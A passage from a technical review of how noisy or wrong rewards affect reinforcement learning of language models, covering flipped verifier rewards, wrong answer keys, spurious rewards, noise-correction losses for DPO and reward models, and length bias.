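Even if the corrected run's lead over the clean run is real, it is hard to explain by regularisation. The explicit regulariser in these runs is the KL penalty, and the correction weakens it relative to the observed rewards. The corrected run has the same average objective and KL weight as the clean run, and differs only in the randomness of the flips. If anything regularised the policy, it must have been that randomness, which can help in some kinds of training.

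However, the uncorrected runs had the same flip rates and signal-to-noise ratio as the corrected ones. At the three noise levels where the corrected Llama runs beat the clean baseline, the uncorrected runs finished 5.6, 5.9 and 12.7 points below it. If random flips had improved generalisation by five points in one run, they should not have left a nearly identical run six points worse off. Qwen3-0.6B, trained on the same problems at the same noise levels, showed no benefit.

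The paper's theory suggests one way noise could help. The guarantee that a GRPO update improves the policy contains a penalty term that becomes very large for questions the policy almost always or almost never solves, because the standard deviation of the clean rewards is close to zero for those questions. Noise keeps the standard deviation away from zero, which flattens the term. El Mansouri and colleagues add that training with a fixed β, as in their experiments, does not benefit from this. Dr.GRPO, which produced all the wins, does not have this term because it does not divide by the standard deviation.

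Overfitting is plausible, since the policy trains on the same 7,473 problems ten times and could learn their answers. The paper doesn't report accuracy on the training problems, so we can't tell whether the clean run had a wider gap between training and test accuracy than the corrected one. El Mansouri and colleagues evaluated on the test set after five and ten epochs but published only the final scores. If the clean run declined after epoch five while the corrected run kept improving, that would be the first real evidence of the regularisation they propose.

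## Wrong answer keys in the training data

El Mansouri and colleagues introduced random errors, whereas a wrong answer key produces the same error every time. Correct responses to its question are always rejected, and any wrong response that matches the key is rewarded. Even so, two papers from 2025 suggested that models could learn mathematics almost as well from badly corrupted rewards as from clean ones. A re-check in 2026 found that many supposedly wrong keys in one of these studies were right, and that keys verified to be wrong reduced accuracy more.

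### Flipped questions and rewarded phrases

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped the rewards for a random share of the questions. On a flipped question, all four sampled responses received the opposite reward, 0 if right and 1 if wrong. They flipped whole questions because they expected that flipping single responses would only slow training. They trained with PPO, which uses a second network to estimate the baseline that GRPO takes from the group mean.

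With 40% of the questions flipped, the best score on MATH-500 during training was only 3.8 points below the clean run's. Gupta and Joshi cite this result in their survey. Training collapsed only when 50% were flipped. On two harder tests, GPQA (science questions) and AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), the run with 20% flips reached a higher peak than the clean run. Lv and colleagues attribute this to larger fluctuations on difficult tests, which seems right, especially since a peak score comes from the luckiest moment of a run. The rewards in that run were never corrected, so a noisy run can beat its clean-reward baseline without correction.

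The researchers suspected that responses with wrong answers still contain useful reasoning. To test this, they stopped checking answers and gave a reward of 0.025 for each of 40 common phrases, such as "we know that". The policy's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21% and then declined, because it kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space before giving an answer.

The tolerance of flips has a simpler explanation, though. With 40% of questions flipped, the other 60% push the policy the right way and the flipped ones push it exactly the wrong way. If the flipped questions are a random sample, the average update is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 times the clean one and points in the same direction. At 50% the average update is zero, and training collapsed at that level. Lv and colleagues also used no KL penalty, which would have opposed the weaker signal. The policy also had little chance to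 memorise a flipped question, because the 150 steps they show, at 128 questions each, cover only a third of the data.

Lv and colleagues report that training with 40% flips raised Qwen2.5-7B from 5% to 72% on MATH-500. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, measured the same model at 41.6% before any training, using a different prompt. More than half of the 67-point rise may therefore come from learning to present answers in a format the checker could parse. Llama-3.1-8B tolerated much less noise, and Lv and colleagues limit their claim to models that already reason well after pretraining.

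They found that training tolerated less noise on open-ended questions, where a reward model supplied the score. GPT-4o compared the trained policies' answers to 200 questions. The policy trained with an 85%-accurate reward model had a net win rate only 4 points above the one trained with a 75%-accurate model, but 25 points above the one trained with a 65%-accurate model. Adding the phrase reward to the 65%-accurate model's low scores cut the 25-point gap to 8. The less accurate reward models also gave scores that were closer together, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of accuracy.

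### Wrong and random rewards

Shao and colleagues replaced the rewards altogether. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, with GRPO, using each of five rewards separately. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training, and the table gives the gains after 300 steps.

| Reward | What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | A right answer | 29.1 |
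| Majority vote | The model's own most common answer, from 64 attempts before training | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | The most common answer, only on questions where it was marked wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Any response, with probability 0.5 | 21.4 |
| Format | Any response with something in the answer box | 13.8 |

Training on wrong answers thus led to scores only 5 points lower than training on true ones. But the result depended heavily on the model. The wrong-answer reward also helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, while OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only with true answers. Llama models mostly stayed the same or got worse under the wrong and random rewards.

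Shao and colleagues trace much of the difference to behaviour learned in pretraining. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it could not run the code and made up the output. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. Under every wrong or uninformative reward, the share of responses with code rose to about 90% or more. On average across the reward types, 58.3% of the accuracy gain came from questions where the model switched from plain language to code.

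Shao and colleagues then used a prompt to induce the habit of reasoning in code. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points and that of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4. So a poor reward can raise scores by making a useful existing habit more frequent, which researchers call elicitation. Code is only part of the explanation, because when they withheld rewards from responses containing Python, the format reward stopped helping but the wrong-answer reward still gave its full gain on MATH-500. They suggest that many wrong keys are close to the correct answer, and that matching any key at least requires a complete, readable answer.

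The random reward is harder to explain, since its average advantage is zero for every response. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute its effect to clipping, which limits how far training can push a token's probability (a token is a word or part of a word). With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise to 0.12 or fall to 0.08. A token at 0.9 can fall only to 0.72, but clipping doesn't limit its rise, because a 20% increase would take it past 1. Random rewards therefore tend to make the model more likely to write what it already writes most often.

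Without clipping, random rewards no longer gave a dependable gain, and Shao and colleagues found that runs with different seeds rose or fell by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* similarly describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are. (*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) treats entropy as a stabiliser that cannot replace informative rewards.)

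The size of these gains is also in dispute. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower starting scores than official or standardised evaluations, so better prompts and answer extraction could produce part of the gain without training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggest that Qwen models may have memorised test questions. On AIME 2025, which is newer than all the models' training data, the rewards other than true answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

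### Re-checking the wrong answers

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked a random sample of 20 supposedly wrong keys from the set that Shao and colleagues had used and found that eight were right. Some of these questions had several valid answers, but the reference listed only one. In other cases, the checking software had failed to recognise the right answer in a different notation.

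Zhu and Kang then filtered the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed all the valid answers it could find for each problem, and a symbolic checker compared the supposedly wrong key with the list. GPT-5 then judged whether the keys that still looked wrong were equivalent to any listed answer. The researchers checked samples of 100 judgements by hand, revised the judge's instructions when they found errors, and repeated this until a fresh sample contained none. With no errors in 100, the judge's true error rate is probably below 3%.

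The filter removed 16.4% of the set and left 12,769 problems. Missing valid answers accounted for 9.0 percentage points of this, and failures to recognise equivalent answers for the rest. Zhu and Kang write that at least 16% of the keys were right, which is slightly too strong because any problems GPT-5 Pro removed by mistake would inflate the 16.4%. They argue that such mistakes are harmless because they only make the set smaller. The 16.4% could also be too low. If it were the true share, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more right keys only about 1% of the time. The first sample may by chance have contained unusually many right keys, or GPT-5 Pro may have missed some valid answers.

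Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong keys for three epochs, using GRPO with groups of 16 responses. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC (another mathematics competition). It was 1.2 to 5.6 points lower than with a reward for format alone. When they varied the share of wrong keys, the drop in accuracy grew from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

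They also measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a question is right. The policy trained on wrong keys beat the untrained model it started from only at k = 1. With more attempts it fell behind by up to 6.1 points, so it solved fewer different problems. Wrong keys therefore probably did more than delay learning, since the policy lost solutions that the untrained model could find. The clean run beat all the others by 4.6 to 16.6 points.

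Zhu and Kang call the cause a "confirmation bias loop". The wrong keys came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself, so the model already tended to give those answers. It found them easily, received rewards for them and explored fewer alternatives. Average reward was 149% higher than in the clean run, and entropy was 9% lower. Responses also became shorter, falling from 1,343 to 932 tokens on AIME.

Part of the difference in reward comes from how the set was built. It contains questions on which the model's most common answer was marked wrong, so the model will often receive reward when the key has that answer. The timing of the drop in accuracy is better evidence for the loop. The policy's accuracy peaked at about step 200 and then declined, while the clean run kept improving until about step 600. At 64 questions per step, the first pass through the data ends at step 200. The decline therefore began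 when the wrong keys started to repeat, but one coincidence cannot establish that repetition caused it.

The filtered experiment shows that wrong keys do harm, but it doesn't show that right keys hidden among the wrong ones explain the earlier result. The gap between policies trained on right and wrong keys was 5 points for Shao and colleagues after 300 steps and 9 for Zhu and Kang after 600, by which time the policy trained on wrong keys had been getting worse for two epochs. Zhu and Kang do not report a run on the unfiltered set with their own settings. Their other results suggest that filtering made only a modest difference. A straight line between their losses at 10% and 100% wrong keys gives a loss of about 8.3 points at 83.6% wrong keys, only 1.5 points less than with every key wrong.

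The format reward finished 10 points behind the wrong-answer reward on MATH-500 in Shao and colleagues' experiments, but ahead of it in Zhu and Kang's. The format reward never uses the answer key, so correcting keys also cannot explain why it did relatively better. Scores also changed a lot within runs. Shao and colleagues' format run scored 71.4% after 150 steps and about 63% after 300. Differences in set-up and training length probably explain much of the disagreement.

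Zhu and Kang also tried answer keys unrelated to the question, each a random whole number from 1 to 1,000. Accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* makes the general point that a label affects training only if the policy can produce responses that match it. Although a policy should rarely match a random number, GRPO strongly reinforces the matches that do occur. When only one response in a group of 16 is rewarded, it receives an advantage of 3.87, and the other 15 receive −0.26 each. Over many questions, this may teach the policy to guess.

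### Why a global correction cannot repair a wrong key

Suppose question A has a correct answer key and question B has a wrong one. The policy answers each question correctly half the time. On B, it gives the key's wrong answer 30% of the time and other wrong answers 20% of the time.

Across the two questions, the verifier rejects half of the correct responses, so ρ− is 0.5. It accepts 30% of the wrong ones, so ρ+ is 0.3 and the signal factor c is 0.2. The correction turns an observed reward of 1 into (1 − 0.3) / 0.2 = 3.5 and an observed reward of 0 into −0.3 / 0.2 = −1.5. The advantages in the table are rewards minus the question's average reward, as in Dr.GRPO with a very large group.

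| Response | Observed reward | Corrected reward | Advantage without correction | Advantage with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| A, wrong | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| B, right | 0 | −1.5 | −0.3 | −1.5 |
| B, wrong, matches the key | 1 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| B, wrong, any other | 0 | −1.5 | −0.3 | −1.5 |

The correction only multiplies every advantage by five. On B it still rewards the wrong answer and penalises the right one, and sampling more responses will not change that. It nevertheless passes the usual test perfectly, because the corrected reward averages exactly 1 for right responses and 0 for wrong ones over both questions.

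Even separate error rates for each question would not fully solve the problem. On B the verifier rejects every right response and accepts 60% of wrong ones, so c is −0.6. The correction would then give the answer in the key −0.67 and every other response 1. The policy would no longer learn the mistaken key, but it would get the same reward for a right answer as for a wrong answer that differs from the key. The observed rewards for B don't contain the information needed to distinguish the two, so that information would have to come from a better key or a second check.

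Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction of Cai and colleagues on a dataset in which half the answer keys were wrong, and gave it the true share of wrong keys. They also tried Dr.GRPO and three methods that change how training clips updates or selects responses (DAPO, SAPO and truncated importance sampling). None beat plain GRPO trained on the same data by more than 2 points on every benchmark. All scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean data, and none improved pass@k.

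The two-question example predicts this result, but it is weaker evidence against correction than it looks. Forward correction gives every rewarded response one weight and every unrewarded response another, so if GRPO standardises the group afterwards, it cancels this correction too. Zhu and Kang list the division by the standard deviation as switched off only for Dr.GRPO. They also set the KL weight to zero, so even a correction that survived as a change of scale would have had little effect. Under those conditions, forward correction might have made no difference to random flips either.

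The share of wrong keys is also not quite the ρ− that the correction needs, because ρ− depends on which questions the policy answers correctly. If the policy solves 60% of attempts on questions with good keys and 20% on an equal number with bad keys, then ρ− is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, although half the keys are wrong. ρ− will also change as the policy learns. The example still shows that a better estimate would not have made the method work.

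### Human errors in database queries

Wrong answers written by a model may be unusually harmful because the same model can reproduce them so easily. Zhu and Kang therefore studied mistakes made by people. They took 600 tasks from the training set of BIRD, a collection of questions about databases. Each question comes with a reference query in SQL, the language used to retrieve the data. One researcher proposed corrections, a second checked them, and a third settled disagreements. They corrected errors in 372 tasks, or 62%.

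They trained five open models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and the corrected tasks. A model earned a reward of 1 if its query returned the same result as the reference query. They tested the models on a version of BIRD's Mini-Dev set in which the company Arcwise had corrected 161 of 498 tasks, so that errors in the test would not favour models trained on similar errors.

All five models scored lower when trained on the original tasks, by 5.7 to 12.1 points. Forward correction with a rate of 0.62 did not consistently help. Models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below the clean runs, and GPT-OSS-120B did significantly worse with it than with plain GRPO. The rate is again only approximate, because a faulty reference query can return the right result by luck, and then a right response still earns its reward.

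This is the stronger half of the study because the results agree across five models. The mathematics results all come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose unusual response to poor rewards led Shao and colleagues to recommend testing on other models. Zhu and Kang plot confidence intervals for some comparisons but do not state how many times they repeated training. For two independent scores near 75% on MATH-500, the choice of questions alone gives the difference a standard error of about 2.7 points. The 9-point loss is more than three times that, but the 3.1-point gap between the best method and clean data is only slightly larger and could be due to chance. AIME 2024 and 2025 together have only 60 questions, so each question is worth 1.7 points.

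Both tasks have answers that a program can check, and Zhu and Kang leave open whether their results extend to open-ended work or to rewards for individual steps. They also overstate the opposing case at one point, saying that Lv and colleagues trained models successfully on random rewards, when training in that study collapsed once the share of flipped rewards reached 50%. Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of an investment firm, sponsored some of the research and is one of Kang's two affiliations.

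### Random and systematic errors in theory and experiment

*Rate or Fate?* gives a mathematical account of when errors only slow learning and when they reverse it. Let p be the share of wrong responses to one prompt, σ the standard deviation of its observed rewards, and η the learning rate. Under GRPO without clipping or a KL penalty, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (c / σ) · p²(1 − p)²

This is the source of the rule that the sign of c determines whether a policy learns or collapses. Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as c is positive, random errors affect how fast the policy learns but not its final result.

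The equation applies to each prompt separately, which matters when some answer keys are wrong. In the two-question example, c is 0.2 on average but 1 for question A and −0.6 for question B, so the policy should learn the right answer to A and unlearn the right answer to B. As the answer in B's key displaces other wrong answers, the verifier accepts a growing share of wrong responses and c falls towards −1. The theory treats prompts as independent, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. Sharing parameters can help if good habits learned on A carry over to B, or do harm if a faulty method rewarded on B spreads to questions with correct keys.

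The equation also shows that a slower rate can greatly lengthen training. Late in clean training, p falls roughly as 4/(η²t²), where t is training time. With false negatives, it falls only as √(ρ−(1 − ρ−)) / (ηct). At ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2, reaching 1% wrong responses takes about three times as long as with clean rewards, and reaching 0.1% takes nine times as long. A run with a fixed budget may therefore stop long before it reaches the predicted final result.

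With false positives alone, late training slows only by a constant factor of 1/√c. Early on, though, false positives can slow learning more than false negatives do. If 15% of responses are right, the equation gives learning about a third faster with ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.6 than with the two rates swapped, because the observed rewards vary less and GRPO divides by a smaller number. This may be why the code-generation run with mostly false negatives did slightly better than the one with mostly false positives at the same c.

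The weak point of this account is its assumption that error rates stay constant. In the decimal-sum experiments of Egashira and colleagues, systematic errors let the rates change during training. A verifier with errors on one side of the true answer could make training collapse, while one with errors on both sides, and therefore a strictly higher error rate, led only to a plateau. Ranking the two verifiers by average error rate would have wrongly favoured the first.

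Neither c nor the verifier's average error rate measures what else the policy learns along with the rewarded feature. When the word "python" was rewarded, the policy also began inventing program output, which ruined its accuracy on the decimal sums. Shao and colleagues had used almost the same reward, for the word "python" alone, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its MATH-500 accuracy went up. That model's invented outputs were often right. The effect of a reward error therefore depends on the habits that pretraining has attached to the rewarded behaviour.

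In a brief discussion of Zhu and Kang, Egashira and colleagues accept that verifier failures can harm training, but object that such studies do not isolate which error patterns cause delay, plateau or collapse. They also describe the wrong keys as samples from "another LLM", although the model that wrote them was the one Zhu and Kang trained. This matters for the confirmation loop, because another model's mistakes would be less likely to match the policy's own tendencies.

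Their decimal-sum experiments do not reproduce a wrong key either, because the policy could still earn rewards with right answers, if necessary by changing the format. With a wrong key, the right answer gets a reward of 0 in any format, and only a particular mistake earns a reward.

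## Mislabelled human preferences and biased reward models

Human raters usually see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, so a mistake produces a swapped pair, in which the worse response is labelled "preferred". *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) cites consistency rates of only 60–70% among annotators for Anthropic and NVIDIA, and studies that found noise in 20–40% of open preference data. If consistency means that two raters agree, and all disagreement comes from independent mistakes, each rater swaps between 18% and 28% of pairs. Some disagreement surely reflects taste, so the real share of mistakes is probably lower.

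### How swapped pairs enter the loss

A reward model learns from these pairs by giving each response a score. Write m, the margin, for the score of the response labelled as better minus the score of the other. The usual Bradley–Terry model turns the margin into the probability that a rater would choose that response, 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), and training minimises

L(m) = log(1 + e^(−m))

This loss is near zero when the model scores the option labelled as better far above the other, and large when it ranks the pair the other way.

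DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the policy on the same loss without a separate reward model. Its score for a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. β acts like the KL weight, because a larger β lets the policy reach the same margin while staying closer to the starting model.

Swapping a label reverses the sign of m. If annotators swap a random share ε of labels, a pair that should contribute L(m) contributes on average

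(1 − ε) · L(m) + ε · L(−m)

Both error rates equal ε here, so the signal factor c is 1 − 2ε. Swapped pairs compress large differences in reward more than small ones, whereas random flips of a verifier's verdict shrink every difference by the same factor. Suppose ε is 0.2 and error-free raters would all choose the same response. The labels then split 80–20, and the best-fitting margin is log 4, or 1.39, however much better that response is. The order of the two responses stays the same as long as ε is below one half.

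### Subtracting the swapped loss or adding it

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, carry the 2013 correction for mislabelled examples over to preference pairs. They calculate the loss for the pair as labelled, subtract a share of the loss for the same pair with its label swapped, and rescale:

unbiased loss = [(1 − ε) · L(m) − ε · L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random swaps, this equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. An older heuristic, which Mitchell called conservative DPO in 2023, adds the second term:

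conservative loss = (1 − ε) · L(m) + ε · L(−m)

This is label smoothing, a standard technique in classification, applied to two classes. It treats every label as only 1 − ε certain.

The change of sign has a large effect. Suppose 90% of error-free raters would prefer response A to response B, and 20% of labels are swapped. The share of labels favouring A is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. With many labels for this pair, the four options lead to these fits:

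| Labels and loss | Fitted preference for A | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 90% | 2.20 |
| Noisy labels, ordinary loss | 74% | 1.05 |
| Noisy labels, unbiased loss | 90% | 2.20 |
| Noisy labels, conservative loss | 64.4% | 0.59 |

The unbiased loss restores the noisy preference to its clean value, while the conservative loss moves it even closer to 50%. A is still preferred in every row. In DPO, a smaller margin at the same β means that the policy stays closer to its starting model.

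Most datasets have only one label per pair, which makes the unbiased loss harder to use. Each pair affects the model in proportion to a weight, which is 1 / (1 + e^m) for the ordinary loss, where m is the margin by which the model fits the pair. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the unbiased loss adds ε / (1 − 2ε) to this weight and that the conservative loss subtracts ε. At ε = 0.2, a pair with a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.05 under the ordinary loss, 0.38 under the unbiased loss and −0.15 under the conservative one. The conservative loss therefore reduces margins once they pass 1.39. The unbiased loss keeps widening them for both correct and swapped pairs, because its weight never falls below 0.33. It has no lower limit for a single pair, so a flexible model can keep reducing it indefinitely.

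Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory by assuming that the parameters are bounded. They prove an upper bound on the policy's error that grows with 1 / (1 − 2ε), so the number of pairs needed to reach a given error grows with the square of that factor. By this bound, noisy labels require about 1.6 times as many pairs as clean labels at ε = 0.1, and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

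### The unbiased loss against clean labels

Chowdhury and colleagues tested both remedies against clean labels on film reviews from the IMDb website. GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, continued the first 20 tokens of each review, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which was higher for positive reviews. They kept only pairs whose true rewards differed by more than 0.1, swapped labels with a probability of 0.4, and trained on 10,000 pairs. The table gives the mean true reward of the trained policies. In the second row, they trained a reward model on the labels and then used PPO to train the policy.

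| Method | Clean labels | Noisy, ordinary loss | Noisy, conservative loss | Noisy, unbiased loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The unbiased loss recovered all the performance lost to the noise with DPO, and about three quarters of it with a reward model. Neither run beat the runs trained on clean labels, but this test could hardly have shown an improvement over them, because they had already scored 0.99 and a classifier's score presumably cannot exceed 1.

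The published standard deviations appear to measure the spread between reviews, so they don't show how much scores vary by chance between training runs. The uncorrected DPO run, for example, has a mean of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.32, as it would if 88% of reviews scored 1 and the rest scored 0. The same run scored 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 after 600, so a gap of a few hundredths at one checkpoint means little. The unbiased run scored 0.99 at all five checkpoints, which is more convincing than its final score alone.

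The poor result of conservative DPO makes sense at such a high noise level. Swapping 40% of labels turns a unanimous preference into a 60–40 split, and smoothing at the same rate reduces it to 52–48. The fitted margin falls from 0.41 to 0.08, so training should change the policy little. It is less clear why smoothing helped the reward model, since the same arithmetic applies there. PPO can still learn from small reward differences if they rank responses correctly, but that would explain only why smoothing did no harm.

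Chowdhury and colleagues also used Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, where nobody knows the true ε. They tried four values with the unbiased loss, found that 0.1 gave the best accuracy on a subset of the test set, and used the same value for conservative DPO. The trained policies' win rates against the responses that raters had preferred improved on the starting model's by these percentages:

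| Policy model | Ordinary DPO | Conservative DPO | Unbiased loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 22.20 | 18.34 | 24.32 |
| Llama-2-7B | 45.78 | 39.16 | 51.20 |

The order is the same for both models, although Llama-2-13B-chat judged the first and GPT-4 the second. These results support using the correction over no correction, but the unbiased loss had the advantage of a tuned ε. The dataset has no clean version, so the results cannot show whether the correction would match training on clean labels.

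### Why smoothing can help with noisy labels

Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, found that smoothing noisy labels often works in image classification, although the algebra alone suggests it shouldn't. Smoothing adds the average loss over all classes, while the unbiased correction, which they call backward correction, subtracts it. With two classes and matching rates, their formulas are exactly the conservative and unbiased losses.

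The experiments used three image collections with 20% of the training labels replaced by random ones, and measured accuracy on clean labels. On ImageNet, label smoothing raised accuracy from 70.86% to at most 71.55%. Forward correction, which passes the model's predictions through the estimated error rates before comparing them with the labels, reached 73.35%. Label smoothing also clearly beat uncorrected training on the smaller CIFAR collections, where each run was repeated five times. Backward correction did worse than no correction at low settings of its noise parameter and better at high ones.

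Lukasik and colleagues attribute the benefit of label smoothing to shrinkage, which keeps the network's weights smaller and stops the network from becoming confident about any single example. A breakdown of the CIFAR-100 training images supports this. With moderate smoothing, the network reproduced the wrong label on 8.3% of the mislabelled images, down from 17.9%, and gave the true label on 53.0%, up from 39.9%. Smoothing distorts the training target, but if a network can memorise wrong labels, fitting the undistorted target too closely may do more harm.

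This makes a high score for a corrected run harder to interpret. In the CIFAR experiments, every method did best with its noise parameter set well above the true noise rate, although in theory backward correction should work best at the true rate. The parameter was therefore doing something other than describing the noise, and tuning it on test accuracy also tunes a regulariser. Backward correction also raised the network's calibration error, the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 0.111 to 0.266, compared with 0.156 for smoothing at the same setting. Poor calibration could matter more for a reward model than for an image classifier, because reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores as well as their order.

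*A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022) cites later work in which smoothing blurred predictions too much at high noise levels and could make training less robust. This is consistent with the result of conservative DPO with 40% of labels swapped. The IMDb policies were also trained on each pair less than twice on average, so they had little opportunity to memorise the wrong labels.

### Limiting the influence of suspect pairs

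Using a single ε assumes that all labels are equally likely to be wrong. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each pair its own offset, δ, which can account for a label that is unlikely under the model. Its method, R3M, replaces m with m + δ in the loss and adds a penalty of λ for each unit of δ, so most offsets stay at zero.

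The best offset δ is log(1/λ − 1) minus the margin when that is positive, and zero otherwise, so no pair can have a weight above λ in training. With λ = 0.3, a pair that the model ranks against its label by a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.95. R3M therefore limits the harm that a wrong label can do, without trying to make the errors cancel on average or needing an estimate of ε. Bukharin and colleagues prove that it recovers the true reward if the share of wrong labels shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, so the guarantee doesn't cover a constant 20% of swapped pairs.

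The first tests of R3M used three simulated robots, with preference labels generated from a known reward. Some labels were more random when the two clips were close in quality, some came from a short-sighted rater who gave more weight to the end of each clip, and some were reversed for the pairs with the clearest difference. Each training set-up ran with ten random seeds. The score was the robot's return divided by the return of a policy trained directly on the true reward.

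R3M scored higher than the ordinary loss in 26 of the 27 combinations of task and noise. On the HalfCheetah robot with the mildest random noise, R3M scored 0.97 and the ordinary loss scored 0.96. When large numbers of clear preferences were reversed, both failed, with R3M scoring 0.21 and the ordinary loss 0.09.

The comparison with the true reward is useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of label noise. Training on the true reward skips the step of learning a reward from preference pairs, so the resulting policy's lead reflects the performance lost in that step as well as the performance lost to noise. A run on error-free preferences would separate the two. R3M also had an extra setting to tune, λ, and Bukharin and colleagues chose settings by the return of the resulting policy.

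Part of R3M's gain probably doesn't come from correcting wrong labels. In the random-noise experiments, the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward divided by a constant. With enough data, the ordinary loss would recover that scaled reward, which has the same best policy as the true reward. Yet on the Ant robot at the middle noise level, R3M raised the score from 0.67 to 0.85 and reduced the standard deviation from 0.34 to 0.07. The ordinary loss had no bias to remove there, so R3M must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making training on limited data more stable.

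For language models, Bukharin and colleagues added the offsets to DPO and trained Llama-2 7B on unmodified human preference data. Claude 3 Sonnet judged the trained models' responses against the starting model's on 800 prompts per task. R3M won 64.1% of the dialogue comparisons and 62.1% of the summary comparisons, against 59.9% and 57.7% for ordinary DPO. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so R3M's leads of just over 4 points are suggestive but not decisive. A simpler method, which discards doubtful pairs and trains again, did about as well as R3M on summaries (62.6%) and worse on dialogue (55.1%), and used twice the compute. Neither task included a run with clean labels for comparison.

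R3M gave a positive offset to 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs. Claude 3 agreed less often with the labels of those pairs, but these percentages aren't error rates, because the number of offsets depends on λ and an ordinary mistake between two similar responses may never receive one. Chowdhury and colleagues' best setting for the same dialogue data was ε = 0.1, but that value also came from tuning, so it doesn't measure the error rate either.

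Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, intervene later, when the reward model scores the policy's responses. They sample baseline responses to each prompt in advance, then subtract the baseline's reward from each new response's reward during PPO. They report substantial improvements in evaluations by both GPT models and humans, and say the method penalises uncertain rewards and reduces variance in training.

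El Mansouri and colleagues point out that this approach has no formal model of the noise. The subtracted reward is a baseline that depends only on the prompt, so it leaves the average update unchanged and probably cannot restore a signal that random errors have shrunk. If a reward model scores longer responses higher, they will still score higher after the subtraction.

### Length, flattery and formatting

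A bias that raters share, such as favouring longer responses, is a systematic error, and correcting for random swaps can make it worse. Suppose two responses are equally good, so the clean preference is 50%, but raters choose the longer one 70% of the time. With ε, the assumed swap rate, set to 0.2, the unbiased loss corrects the 70% as if random mistakes had weakened a stronger preference, and so it fits 83%. The conservative loss would fit 62%, which is closer to the truth, but it also weakens justified preferences.

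*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) describes DIR, a method that removes a specified bias by keeping the relevant feature out of the reward model's score. To remove length bias, a small classifier uses the difference between the reward model's internal representations of two responses to predict whether the preferred one is longer. The reward model learns to rank the pairs while making this prediction difficult.

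The penalty is an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It compares the log-probability that the classifier gives to the correct length label with the average it gives to the labels of all pairs in the batch. If the two labels are equally common and the classifier is always 90% confident in the correct one, the estimate is 1.10. If it can only guess, the estimate is zero. Training alternates between improving the classifier and updating the reward model. (The printed loss has the opposite sign, presumably by mistake, since the text describes a quantity to be minimised.)

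DIR requires knowing which feature is suspect, whereas the unbiased loss requires an error rate. The unbiased loss is also meant to reproduce the clean reward on average, which even a perfect version of DIR would not do. Longer answers are sometimes better because they are more complete, so the clean reward would carry some information about length. Removing all information about length would therefore remove part of the legitimate reward.

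The length penalty only partly removed the link between reward score and response length. Li and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 80,000 preference pairs. On RM-Bench, a test for reward models, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.533 with ordinary training to 0.468 with the penalty. The preferred responses in the training data were on average shorter than the rejected ones, so the model cannot have learned a simple rule that longer is better from the labels.

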